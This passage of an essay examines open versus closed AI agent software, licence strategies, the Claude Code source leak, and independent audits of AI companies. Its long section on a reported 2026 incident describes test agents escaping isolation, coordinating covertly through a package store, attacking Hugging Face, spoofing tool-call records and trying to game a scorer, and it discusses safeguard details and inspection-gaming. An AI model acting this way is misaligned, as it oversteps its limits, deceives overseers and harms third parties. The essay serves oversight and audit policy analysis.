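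This makes it harder for Anthropic or Google to change a protocol for its own benefit, or to charge for it. But large companies still pay many of the people who write the specifications, and a company can add private features on top of a shared protocol. Customers who come to rely on those features are locked in again, even though every product still supports the standard.

Klemperer noted that a technology with a single owner often beats an open one that nobody has a reason to promote. Powerful companies promoted MCP and A2A before handing them to neutral owners, which may be why both spread so quickly.

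### When one company controls the shared code

A company can control open code without owning all the copies if it employs most of the people who understand the code, decides which changes to accept and publishes the version everyone else builds on. Jérémie Haese and Christian Peukert discuss this risk in an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. One of their examples is Elasticsearch, a search engine whose developer changed the licence in 2021, which split the community and led others to build alternative versions. Another is Java, where critics accused Oracle of putting profit ahead of the community's needs after it took over. Their third example, OpenSSL before Heartbleed, had the opposite problem, because hardly any company was looking after it.

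Haese and Peukert's own research is more encouraging. When Microsoft rebuilt its Edge browser on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome, many new contributors joined the project, and reports of flaws and repairs rose sharply. Haese and Peukert then studied 13,740 open-source AI repositories and found that contributions from outsiders increased after a new company began taking part, and stayed higher over the following year.

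The repository figures are good evidence that company involvement needn't drive volunteers away. They are weaker evidence that it attracts volunteers, because companies may choose to join projects that are already becoming popular. The number of contributors also doesn't show who makes the decisions. For instance, Google replaced the Chromium interface that many ad blockers relied on, and Edge followed. Makers of other Chromium browsers could keep the old interface, but they had to maintain it themselves.

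Paperclip's users could be in a similar position. If Paperclip Labs changed the format of exported companies so that they worked best with its own hosting service, anyone could fork the last version with the old format. But new adapters and security patches would appear first in Paperclip Labs' version, and most ready-made companies would probably use the new format. Users could gauge this risk by checking how many of the people able to approve changes work for someone other than Paperclip Labs. It would be even more reassuring if an independent group had already kept a fork secure for a year.

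### Rehearsing a move

An owner could estimate the cost of leaving a supplier by rehearsing the move once a year. The company would export its files, install them with another supplier and connect the agents to a different model. It would then replay 200 of last month's tasks, with outgoing emails and payments blocked, and compare the results. If 30 tasks came out differently and each took two hours to investigate at $100 an hour, investigating them would cost $6,000. The company would also find any missing records and forgotten logins while the old system was still running.

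When OpenAI retired Agent Builder, its remaining users had to move off it. If some of them published how many hours each part of the move took, other companies could replace the invented figures in the table with better ones. An owner who has rehearsed a move can also tell the vendor credibly at what price the company would leave, which helps in a negotiation even if the company stays.

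## Why do companies keep their code closed, or open only part of it?

Companies may keep their code closed because they can't charge customers much extra if those customers can leave cheaply. Closed code also makes a product harder to copy and hides methods that may have taken years to develop. Paperclip Labs nevertheless published its whole orchestration layer at launch, under a licence that lets competitors sell it.

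### Giving away the razor

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole gave the standard explanation in a 2002 article, "Some Simple Economics of Open Source". They first asked why programmers would work for nothing. Some need the program themselves, and others want to show future employers or investors what they can do. Public code suits this second motive because anyone can see who wrote each part and how good it is. Paperclip encourages it by telling job seekers that the fastest way to get noticed is to make a great contribution to the project or build something impressive on top of it.

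Lerner and Tirole compare a company publishing its code to giving away a razor to sell the blades. The company gains when the extra profit on whatever it sells alongside the code exceeds the profit it gives up on the code itself. A company whose product trails the market leader's has little profit to give up, so it has more reason to publish.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor of orchestration software could keep its code closed and make $800,000 a year from 400 customers. If it published the code, 20,000 people would use it, and 5% of them would pay somebody to host it, at a profit of $1,200 each. Hosting would then be worth $1.2 million a year, but the vendor would get only its own share. If C is the profit from the closed product, H the total profit from hosting the open one and s the vendor's share of the hosting, publishing pays when

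s × H > C

Opening the code pays off for this vendor only if it wins more than two-thirds of the hosting customers. If competitors take half of them, the vendor would have done better to keep the code closed.

The formula leaves out some benefits of publishing. Outsiders may fix bugs or write adapters that the vendor would otherwise pay for, and some buyers trust a product more when their own engineers can read its code. A company may also publish code to undercut a rival that charges for the same thing. Google let phone makers use Android for free because it made its money from advertising, and Microsoft, which charged them for Windows Mobile, struggled to compete.

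Some companies go further and give up control of the code. Osborne (2025), in *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 AI software projects that companies had donated to the Linux Foundation. The companies hoped that neutral management would attract outside developers, lower their development costs and give them influence over industry standards.

### How open agent companies earn money

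Paperclip compares its terms with those of six other products for building or running agents. It benefits from looking the most open, but anyone can check the licences.

| Product | What is open | What the company sells or restricts |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, a library for building agents | The library, under the MIT licence | Paid services for deploying agents |
| CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents | The core, under the MIT licence | A cloud platform with features the core may lack |
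| OpenHands, a system for coding agents | Its current interface, under the MIT licence | Cloud and enterprise editions |
| Dify, a visual builder for AI applications | Readable code, under a modified Apache licence | Conditions on hosting it for many customers and on changing the branding |
| Flowise, another visual builder | Most of the code, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Some files and folders under commercial terms |

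LangGraph and CrewAI use something close to a razor-and-blades model, since developers can build agents for free and pay when they want someone else to run them. Dify's hosting condition protects the vendor's share, s, more directly. Competitors need Dify's permission to rent the software out to many customers, so Dify keeps more of the hosting income. n8n's licence, the sixth in the comparison, also restricts commercial resale.

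Such conditions can make a vendor lose users. Thoughtworks' *The zero-cost fallacy* reports on discussions at a retreat for software engineers in June 2026. One participant had restricted a project to non-commercial use, and it stopped growing because developers at companies didn't want to go through a purchasing review. Another described a company that dropped software it depended on and could easily afford, to avoid setting a precedent of paying for open source. These are anonymous anecdotes, so they can't show how common either reaction is.

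Paseo, which makes software for running agents on several machines, promises to publish everything, including the software behind its planned cloud service. It will charge only people who don't want to host the software themselves. This approach helps competitors the most, and it is untested because Paseo is still looking for early partners.

NanoCo offers an open-source agent, NanoClaw, and sells a workplace assistant to companies. Its co-founder Gavriel Cohen told Fortune (2026) that many developers and executives had thought OpenClaw too unsafe to use, and that NanoClaw had attracted them by running the entire agent inside a sandbox. NanoCo raised $12 million in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *NanoCo raises $12M to accelerate NanoClaw* (2026). Investors evidently expect an open agent to attract paying customers, but the funding doesn't show that it has.

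Flowise's users fared worse. The business-software company Workday bought Flowise in August 2025, and the maintainers have since archived the repository and announced the product's end of life. Anyone may still use the Apache-licensed code, but they must maintain it themselves.

### Paperclip's cloud and marketplace

Publishing its code got Paperclip attention. It had 14,200 stars on GitHub after its first week, according to eWeek's *Meet Paperclip* (2026). But other companies have been quicker to charge for hosting it. At the start of December, Paperclip still had only a waiting list for its own cloud service and described cloud deployments as work in progress.

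By then customers could choose between several independent hosts. jurniti's *Paperclip Hosting on a Real microVM* offers the unmodified software from $25 a month and says it isn't an official Paperclip product. PaperclipCloud starts at $69 a month for one company, according to the web-hosting firm Hostinger. Paperclip.inc, an Estonian business, says it runs "the managed Paperclip cloud" and keeps its own fork of the code. None of them seems to publish customer numbers, so we can't estimate how much of the hosting market Paperclip Labs has lost.

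Paperclip Labs would have some advantages over these hosts. Its staff know the code best, and it can install security fixes on its own servers before announcing them. It might also be able to stop others from using the name in misleading ways, because the MIT licence doesn't mention trademarks. It may need to, since a hurried buyer could easily confuse Paperclip.inc with Paperclip Labs, Inc.

Paperclip Labs could also keep some features for paying customers. Open-core vendors often charge for single sign-on and detailed access roles, but Paperclip's README lists both among the things its software covers and mentions no paid edition. The company could change this without asking outside contributors, because the MIT licence allows anyone to put later versions under stricter terms if they keep the original copyright notice.

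The roadmap in an early version of Paperclip's README included Clipmart, a marketplace where users would "buy and sell entire agent companies". The current short roadmap doesn't mention it, and Paperclip gives its ready-made companies away.

These packages would be hard to sell. Suppose a seller charges $50 for a twelve-agent marketing company and the marketplace keeps $10. The buyer could have an AI model reword every job description within minutes, then give the result away. Imported packages can also make a server run commands, as the April flaws showed, so the marketplace would have to inspect what it sold. It might do better to charge for inspection or regular updates than for the files.

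### Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp

Several older software companies started with permissive licences and tightened them after cloud firms began selling the companies' software. Amazon began selling a hosted version of Elastic's search engine, Elasticsearch, in 2015, which its Apache licence allowed. In early 2021 Elastic began offering new versions under a choice of two stricter licences. One bars others from selling the software as a managed service, and the other requires anyone who does so to publish all the software they use to run the service.

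Amazon took the last Apache-licensed version of Elasticsearch and developed it separately as OpenSearch, which it handed to the Linux Foundation in 2024. That August, Elastic returned to open source by adding the AGPL as a third licence option. The AGPL lets anyone host the program, but if they change it, they have to offer their users the changed code. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, said the stricter terms had worked, because Amazon was now committed to its own version and customers no longer confused the two. Elastic's annual revenue grew from about $600 million to nearly $1.5 billion in the four years after adopting the stricter terms, but we don't know how much it would have grown without them.

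Redis, the company behind a fast database of the same name, tightened its licence in March 2024. Within about a week, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others were backing a fork called Valkey. Amazon later priced its hosted Valkey 20% to 33% below its hosted Redis. In May 2025 Redis added the AGPL, an open-source licence, as an option, but it couldn't bring back the companies that had invested in Valkey.

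HashiCorp chose a different compromise for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers. Since August 2023, Terraform's licence has barred the use of its code in competing products, but each version becomes open source after four years. Companies that had built their businesses on Terraform responded by creating a fork called OpenTofu. The fork soon added encryption for the file in which Terraform records a customer's systems, which users had wanted for years. IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion in 2024, despite the fork and the angry reaction to the licence.

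All of these forks had backers who could pay experienced developers. The independent Paperclip hosts look much smaller. If Paperclip Labs tightened its licence, the hosts would have the right to fork the code but might struggle to find people to maintain it.

### What AI does to the calculation

Copyright protects the way a program is written, but not what it does. Competitors have always been free to write their own version, and licences were effective partly because rewriting a program took so much work. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file is encoded, used Claude to rewrite it. He then replaced its licence, which required people to share their changes, with the MIT licence. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that someone who knew the old code so well couldn't claim to have written an independent version.

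If rewrites like this are lawful, a company that dislikes Dify's hosting condition could have a coding agent build a similar product without it. Closed products would lose protection too, since an agent can work from a product's manual and observed behaviour. This would shorten the original vendor's lead.

Participants at the Thoughtworks retreat pointed out that many of the impressive AI rewrites had a precise specification or a good set of tests to work from, and they didn't trust AI to rewrite something as delicate as an encryption library. A company that rewrites a program also has to maintain the result. Open-source projects usually publish their tests, which makes their software easier to copy. The developers of SQLite, a free database found in almost every phone, keep one of their most thorough test suites private, and other vendors may decide to do the same.

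AI may also reduce what maintainers earn from open code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) presents an economic model in which AI agents choose and combine open-source components for their users. Software becomes cheaper to write, but fewer people read the documentation, report faults or otherwise deal with the maintainers. Where maintainers depend on that contact for income or recognition, fewer of them find it worthwhile to publish. The paper suggests that platforms could share revenue with maintainers, or that somebody could pay them directly. The model's results depend on how much maintainers rely on that contact.

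Tailwind Labs fits the model well. It makes a free tool for styling web pages and sells ready-made designs, mostly to people who come to its site to read the documentation. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, even though more people than ever were using the tool. He had just laid off three of his four engineers. Some customers may have stopped buying because AI models can now produce similar designs, which would hurt a closed-source product too.

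Lerner and Tirole found that programmers contribute to open-source projects partly to show employers their talent, and that motive may be weakening too. The Thoughtworks report describes people sending projects large numbers of AI-written changes to improve their portfolios. Employers can learn little about a programmer's talent from such changes, and some maintainers have stopped accepting contributions from outsiders.

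In the earlier example, these effects can change the vendor's decision in either direction. If cheap rewrites cut the closed product's profit from $800,000 to $500,000, the vendor needs only 42% of the hosting market to do as well by publishing the code. But agents can also make it easier for users to host the software themselves, and Paperclip's README already includes a suggestion to ask an agent to install it. If only 2% of the 20,000 users then pay for hosting, the whole market is worth $480,000, so publishing earns less than staying closed even if the vendor hosts all of them.

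### What the laboratories publish

AI laboratories earn most of their money from access to their models, and an agent program may call a model hundreds of times during one job. A laboratory can therefore sell a lot of model use by giving the program away. OpenAI published the code of the command-line version of Codex in April 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Google did the same with Gemini CLI, a similar program, that June. Both companies kept their models and the systems that serve them private.

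It can also help a competitor do that. Within a month of Google releasing Gemini CLI, the Chinese company Alibaba had adapted it into Qwen Code, a version tuned for Alibaba's own models.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and FlashProve but kept the source of Claude Code closed. It had more to lose than a company trying to catch up, because Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). Anthropic also sells flat-rate subscriptions under which heavy users pay much less than the ordinary price per token, and in January it blocked other agent programs from using these subscriptions. Publishing Claude Code's source would probably make it easier for those programs to impersonate it and get around the block.

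### The Claude Code exposure

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Users normally receive the program in a compressed form that is hard to read, but version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a file that developers use to turn the compressed code back into the original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found it on 31 March, and copies were on GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The code had about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, and *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had forked it more than 40,000 times.

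Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the mistake had exposed no customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that releases involved a few manual steps and that the team had got one wrong. The company automated more of the process. It also sent GitHub a copyright notice, which led GitHub to take down about 8,100 repositories, according to TechDefused. Some were legitimate copies of a repository that Anthropic had made public. Anthropic later limited the notice to one repository and 96 forks.

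The leak of Anthropic's source code gave competitors a look at its plans. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the code contained dozens of unreleased features that seemed finished, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. Cherny said most such experiments never come out. Users also learned that Claude Code tracks when they swear or seem frustrated, which Cherny described as one way to tell whether they are having a good experience.

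*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes Claude Code's permission checks, presumably from the leaked copy. An agent working in the background can't open a dialogue to ask the user for permission, so the system refuses any action that would require asking. After a certain number of refusals, it goes back to asking the user. A customer who runs a company of agents could use these details to predict when an unattended agent will get stuck. The security firm Tanium warned that attackers would study the same safeguards.

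Takedown notices also did little to stop rewrites. Within hours of the first notices, a developer named Sigrid Jin used an AI tool to rebuild the core of the program in Python and published it as claw-code. Shrivastava, in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, calls its legal position a grey area. A core rebuilt overnight is far from a reliable product, but it suggests that a company might soon lose the advantage of secrecy once its source code leaks.

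There seem to be no public figures on whether Anthropic lost any customers because of the leak. It may have lost less than the leak's size suggests, because the copies didn't include the model, competitors could already study the published code of Codex and Gemini CLI, and outside developers had already reverse-engineered parts of Claude Code.

### What could shift the balance

Large buyers could make openness more profitable. In the last version of the example, the whole hosting market was worth $480,000 and the closed product $500,000, so opening the code couldn't pay off even if the vendor won all the hosting. If public bodies that insist on open code also bought support worth $200,000 a year in profit, the vendor would need only 62.5% of the hosting market to match the closed product. Haese and Peukert want public buyers to look beyond the licence and ask for evidence that outsiders take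 part in the project and that it responds to problems. Under such a rule, a vendor couldn't win the contract just by putting its code on GitHub and ignoring outsiders.

Liability could also matter. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exempt open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer could publish an orchestration layer without this risk, but a company that makes money from one probably couldn't escape liability by opening the code. Closed vendors would find it harder to hide a fault, because a court can order them to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if they refuse. The rules cover harm to people, such as injury or damage to their property, so a business that lost money because of a faulty budget stop couldn't claim under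 them.

Public money could pay for open code that the market doesn't support. David Siegel, who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, argues in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (2026) that openness a company can switch off at will "is a favor". He wants governments to fund computing power for open research and to require that AI built with public money is open by default. He is mainly concerned with models, whereas an orchestration layer needs maintainers more than computing power. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already pays for the upkeep of widely used open-source components, and could in principle support an orchestration layer too. If the grant went to the original vendor, though, that company would still decide what enters the code.

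## Can outsiders scrutinise an AI organisation without full publication?

A vendor that won't open-source its code can still allow outside scrutiny. It might let everyone read the code but forbid reselling it, or let three people read its internal records for a week. These arrangements differ in who sees what, who pays, and whether the reviewers may disclose what they find.

### Showing the public part of it

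Anyone who reads the code of a source-available release can usually publish what they find. The vendor pays almost nothing and keeps the exclusive right to sell the product. But people who can't use a fix in their own products have less reason to look for faults. The vendor can also leave out the parts outsiders most want to see, as X did with its ranking weights in January.

A vendor could also publish only the rules that decide what agents may do. For the lamp shop, this might be a single page saying that refunds above $500 need a named person's approval. Even a customer who can't program could read and criticise it. The vendor would have to pay to collect the rules in one place, since many products scatter them through the code. Even then, the rest of the program might not follow them. Paperclip's import feature, for example, skipped a sound rule about who could create a company.

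With a delayed release, each version becomes open source after a fixed period. The delay is four years under Terraform's licence and two under the Functional Source License. Both licences let people read the code in the meantime, but a stricter vendor could keep it private until the release date. Paperclip is nine months old, so under those stricter terms outsiders could not yet read even its first version. Once it was released, anyone could discuss the old code, but they might learn little from it about the current product. With a two-year delay, the released code would also lack two years of security fixes.

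In an escrow arrangement, the vendor deposits its code with a third party, which releases it to customers if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Customers usually pay for this. Escrow provides almost no scrutiny, because nobody reads the code before its release except perhaps the escrow company. For an extra fee, that company may check that the deposit builds into a working program. Escrow can also fail to protect customers if the last deposit is a year old, or if the contract covers only bankruptcy and a new owner discontinues the product.

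### Showing a few people more

An auditor chosen by the company can see things that no vendor would publish, such as customers' records and the agents' instructions. Some auditors can only send requests to a system and read the replies, while others can examine the model's parameters and the company's internal documents. The company usually pays for the audit, and its contract sets what the auditor may publish. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and the company can influence even a strict auditor's findings by choosing the questions.

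A regulator can demand records the company would rather keep private, and taxpayers or a levy on the industry cover the cost. Regulators normally have to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little about what they find. They may also lack staff who understand the system, or be shown a version prepared for them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. An AI-run shop could similarly switch on human approval only for the week of an inspection. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions without seeing the code, by measuring them while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

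### Six days at OpenAI

One of the most detailed examples of inspection by chosen outsiders followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI, they got out through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

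OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe spending six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. They spoke to nine of OpenAI's researchers in some depth. They received a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

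About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent, PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name), sent out hundreds of assignments. It asked other agents to act as recruiters. The recruiters persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments, even though doing so would probably make those agents fail their own tasks. The agents had built something like a company, with managers, specialist teams and shared tools. An organisation chart would not have shown any of this, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

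The transcripts also helped correct an early account of the agents' motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's explanation in July that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many had realised their tasks were impossible. They had worked out how to calculate the flags, but believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

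An AI classifier labelled the main motives of 100 agents sampled from those that joined at the busiest time. It labelled around 60 as trying to learn about the scorer and roughly 30 as trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The agents' reasoning showed that many knew the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. A handful briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

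### Had they seen everything?

Someone who investigates using a company's records has to worry about what the company left out. The investigators checked for gaps by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and they could trace only three of those to the roughly 285 transcripts they had at the time, so most of the attack was missing from their evidence.

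The investigators told OpenAI, which later supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced each of 93 to the exact action that produced it and probably found the agent responsible for each of six more.

An auditor could check the lamp shop in the same way, by taking 100 refunds from the payment company's records and looking for each one in the shop's log. A refund that bypassed the approval check would be missing from the log. The test works only if the shop can't edit both sets of records. In the OpenAI case, both sets came from OpenAI, so it could have falsified both if it were determined to deceive, though Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of this.

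The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained "spoofed" tool calls, in which the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The spoofed calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more sophisticated ones would have been harder to notice.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had powered about 5% of the attackers. One of these agents described an attacker's change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

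### What stayed out of reach

The investigators couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody outside the company could test whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse.

OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as 7 to 13 July. The investigators' report gives a formal start date of 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. Agents had been using message boards since May and went on to attack OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were outside the agreed scope.

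The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs are central to deciding how far OpenAI was to blame, but the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of them. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the board or understand its significance, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

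OpenAI's report is a fairly candid account of a serious mistake. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but Wijk and colleagues neither saw the report before publication nor checked its claims. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the report contains essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words, and none of the employees' reasoning. An outsider who wanted to know why the on-call staff let the test continue would need to interview them.

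### Would published code have helped?

If the code and settings had been published, people could have spotted part of the problem beforehand. OpenAI had given many test environments the same login for Artifactory, which didn't keep one user's activity separate from another's. An experienced reader might have pointed out that the agents could communicate through Artifactory, and could also have seen that nothing in OpenAI's version of the test read the transcripts.

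The agents' messages and chains of thought showed that 1,200 agents had formed a hierarchy, and why they attacked Hugging Face, which the code couldn't have shown.

Publication also helped the attackers, in this case the agents, who used the public paper on ExploitGym to work out how the test generated its flags. The paper also led them to expect the transcript check that OpenAI wasn't running, so they spent days trying to deceive a scorer that didn't exist. Human readers can make the same mistake when a published description doesn't match the system in use.

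### Who gets to speak

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others. They could describe the terms of their access, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they pointed out.

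The investigators also admit that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this pressure affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted access closer to that of US transport accident investigators, and suggested that the law should require it after severe incidents.

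Anthropic gave outside reviewers more access and more freedom to publish in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access broadly like that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions in limited categories such as customer data and details of the models' design.

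Other reviewers have weaker rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of reviewer. Those at the lowest level, including the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and don't need permission. Only METR is at the top level, and it may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

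A reviewer chosen by a company can publicly disagree with it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Payment can still compromise a reviewer who is free to publish. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator" and is paying it directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids taking fees from the companies it assesses, but it still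 needs them to grant it access.

### Three investigators or everybody

Supporters of open code can object that a few selected auditors aren't a substitute for collective scrutiny. The people who reported Paperclip's April flaws didn't need an invitation, and one of them started from a stray email, which no list of agreed questions would have included. OpenAI, by contrast, gave three people access to answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. Nobody else can check their classifications against the full transcripts, so any mistakes they made may never be found.

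Selected auditors can see logs and models that the public never will. OpenAI couldn't have put all the transcripts on GitHub, because they contained working attacks and stolen credentials. Auditors can also get similar access at several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

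I find the reply convincing for questions about behaviour, but it doesn't justify keeping the orchestration code secret. Strangers reading the code are good at finding faults such as missing permission checks, while working out why an agent paid a particular invoice requires private records. A company could publish its code and also let auditors see those records. To make the auditors' work easier to check, it could let someone else choose a second team to classify a sample of the same records without seeing the first team's answers.

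The entries in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that the vendor does what it has promised.

| Arrangement | Breadth of scrutiny | Proof about the running system | Help to attackers | Freedom to leave | Cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone, but only the code | Weak without attestation | Considerable for hosted services, less for programs people can download | Good for the software; the model and data are separate | Rivals can sell the product |
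| Source-available release | Anyone, with less reason to take part | Weak without attestation | Much the same as full publication | Limited, since rivals may not be allowed to host it | Low |
| Rules only | Anyone, but a small part of the code | Weak, since the program may ignore the rules | Fairly low | None | Work to separate the rules |
| Delayed release, code private until then | Anyone, years later | Almost none | Low, unless old flaws remain | Some, with an outdated version | Moderate |
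| Escrow | Almost nobody | None | Very low | Some, if the vendor fails | Keeping deposits up to date |
| Chosen auditor | A few people, who may see logs and models | Potentially strong within the agreed scope | Low, unless the auditor leaks | None | Staff time, perhaps fees, and a risk of embarrassment |
| Regulator | A few officials with legal powers | Potentially strong, if the inspection isn't staged | Low, unless the regulator leaks | None directly | Staff time and possible fines |

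A small vendor could combine several of these measures cheaply. It might publish its rules, keep a current copy of the code in escrow and pay for a short audit each year. A customer would then know the stated rules, have some evidence that the software followed them, and have access to the code if the vendor closed.

### Which laws reach an AI-run company?

Most of the new inspection laws cover models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents from a model's provider. If the documents aren't enough, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the model and source code. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

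These powers cover OpenAI and Anthropic but not Paperclip Labs, which doesn't supply a model. The AI Office can also supervise an AI system when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model, so it could supervise a laboratory's agent product built on its own model.

Another part of the AI Act regulates systems according to their use, and it could cover an AI-run company. Software that selects job applicants or decides on dismissals generally counts as high-risk. From December 2027, an organisation using such software will have to arrange human oversight and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Authorities will be able to demand source code from the software's provider if documents and tests aren't enough. If the agent in charge of Andon Labs' Stockholm café chose or dismissed staff, these rules would probably apply to it.

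The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to apply to an orchestration layer itself, because it covers software supplied commercially in the EU, whether or not it includes a model. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. From December 2027, they will also have to provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and publish information about the flaws they fix, even if their code is closed.

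Volunteers who publish open-source software without making money from it are exempt from the Act. Foundations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face fines. Paperclip Labs gives its software away but is preparing a paid hosting service, so it would probably count as a manufacturer if it supplies the software in the EU. A business that only runs Paperclip wouldn't count as a manufacturer, though a business that sold its own fork might. The Act mostly doesn't cover software offered only as a hosted service.

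In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large developers of frontier models from 2028. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, to which people could report misconduct, but it wouldn't require any company to have an audit. Neither is aimed at businesses run by AI agents.

The White House accord on outside auditors is voluntary. UA.News lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the signatories, so independent orchestration vendors and their customers have made no promise under it.

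An older American law may do more for the lamp shop's customer, because it lets the Federal Trade Commission act against businesses that deceive consumers. If the shop advertises that a human approves every refund above $500 and no human does, the Commission could demand the refund log and the server's settings, whether or not the code is public. It would first need a reason to suspect the shop, such as a customer's complaint, and a company without staff has no former employees who could report it.
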